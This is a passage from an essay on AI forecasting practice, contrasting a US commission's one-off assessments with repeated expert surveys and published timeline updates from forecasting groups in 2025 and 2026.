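The lack of repeated measurement did the most damage because it left a doubtful estimate in place for years. The council had recommended regular surveys and reports on milestones, but none appears to have become public. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence understood the problem, comparing a single assessment of AI to trying to "catch lightning in a bottle". It sent Congress and the president several reports in two years but closed in October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out.

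The Forecasting Research Institute has kept the kind of forecasting record a government could have kept. It asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, then asked them again nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute also found out quickly when the panel was wrong. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected AI to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could already manage 3.1 hours.

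Frequent forecasts can still be poor, and an official who reacted to each one would have been confused. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later at the end of 2025 and earlier in April. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines only slightly and wrote that they felt more confident. Three months later they shortened them by years. But they published their definitions, methods and the result that had surprised them, so readers could see what had changed and decide how much to believe.
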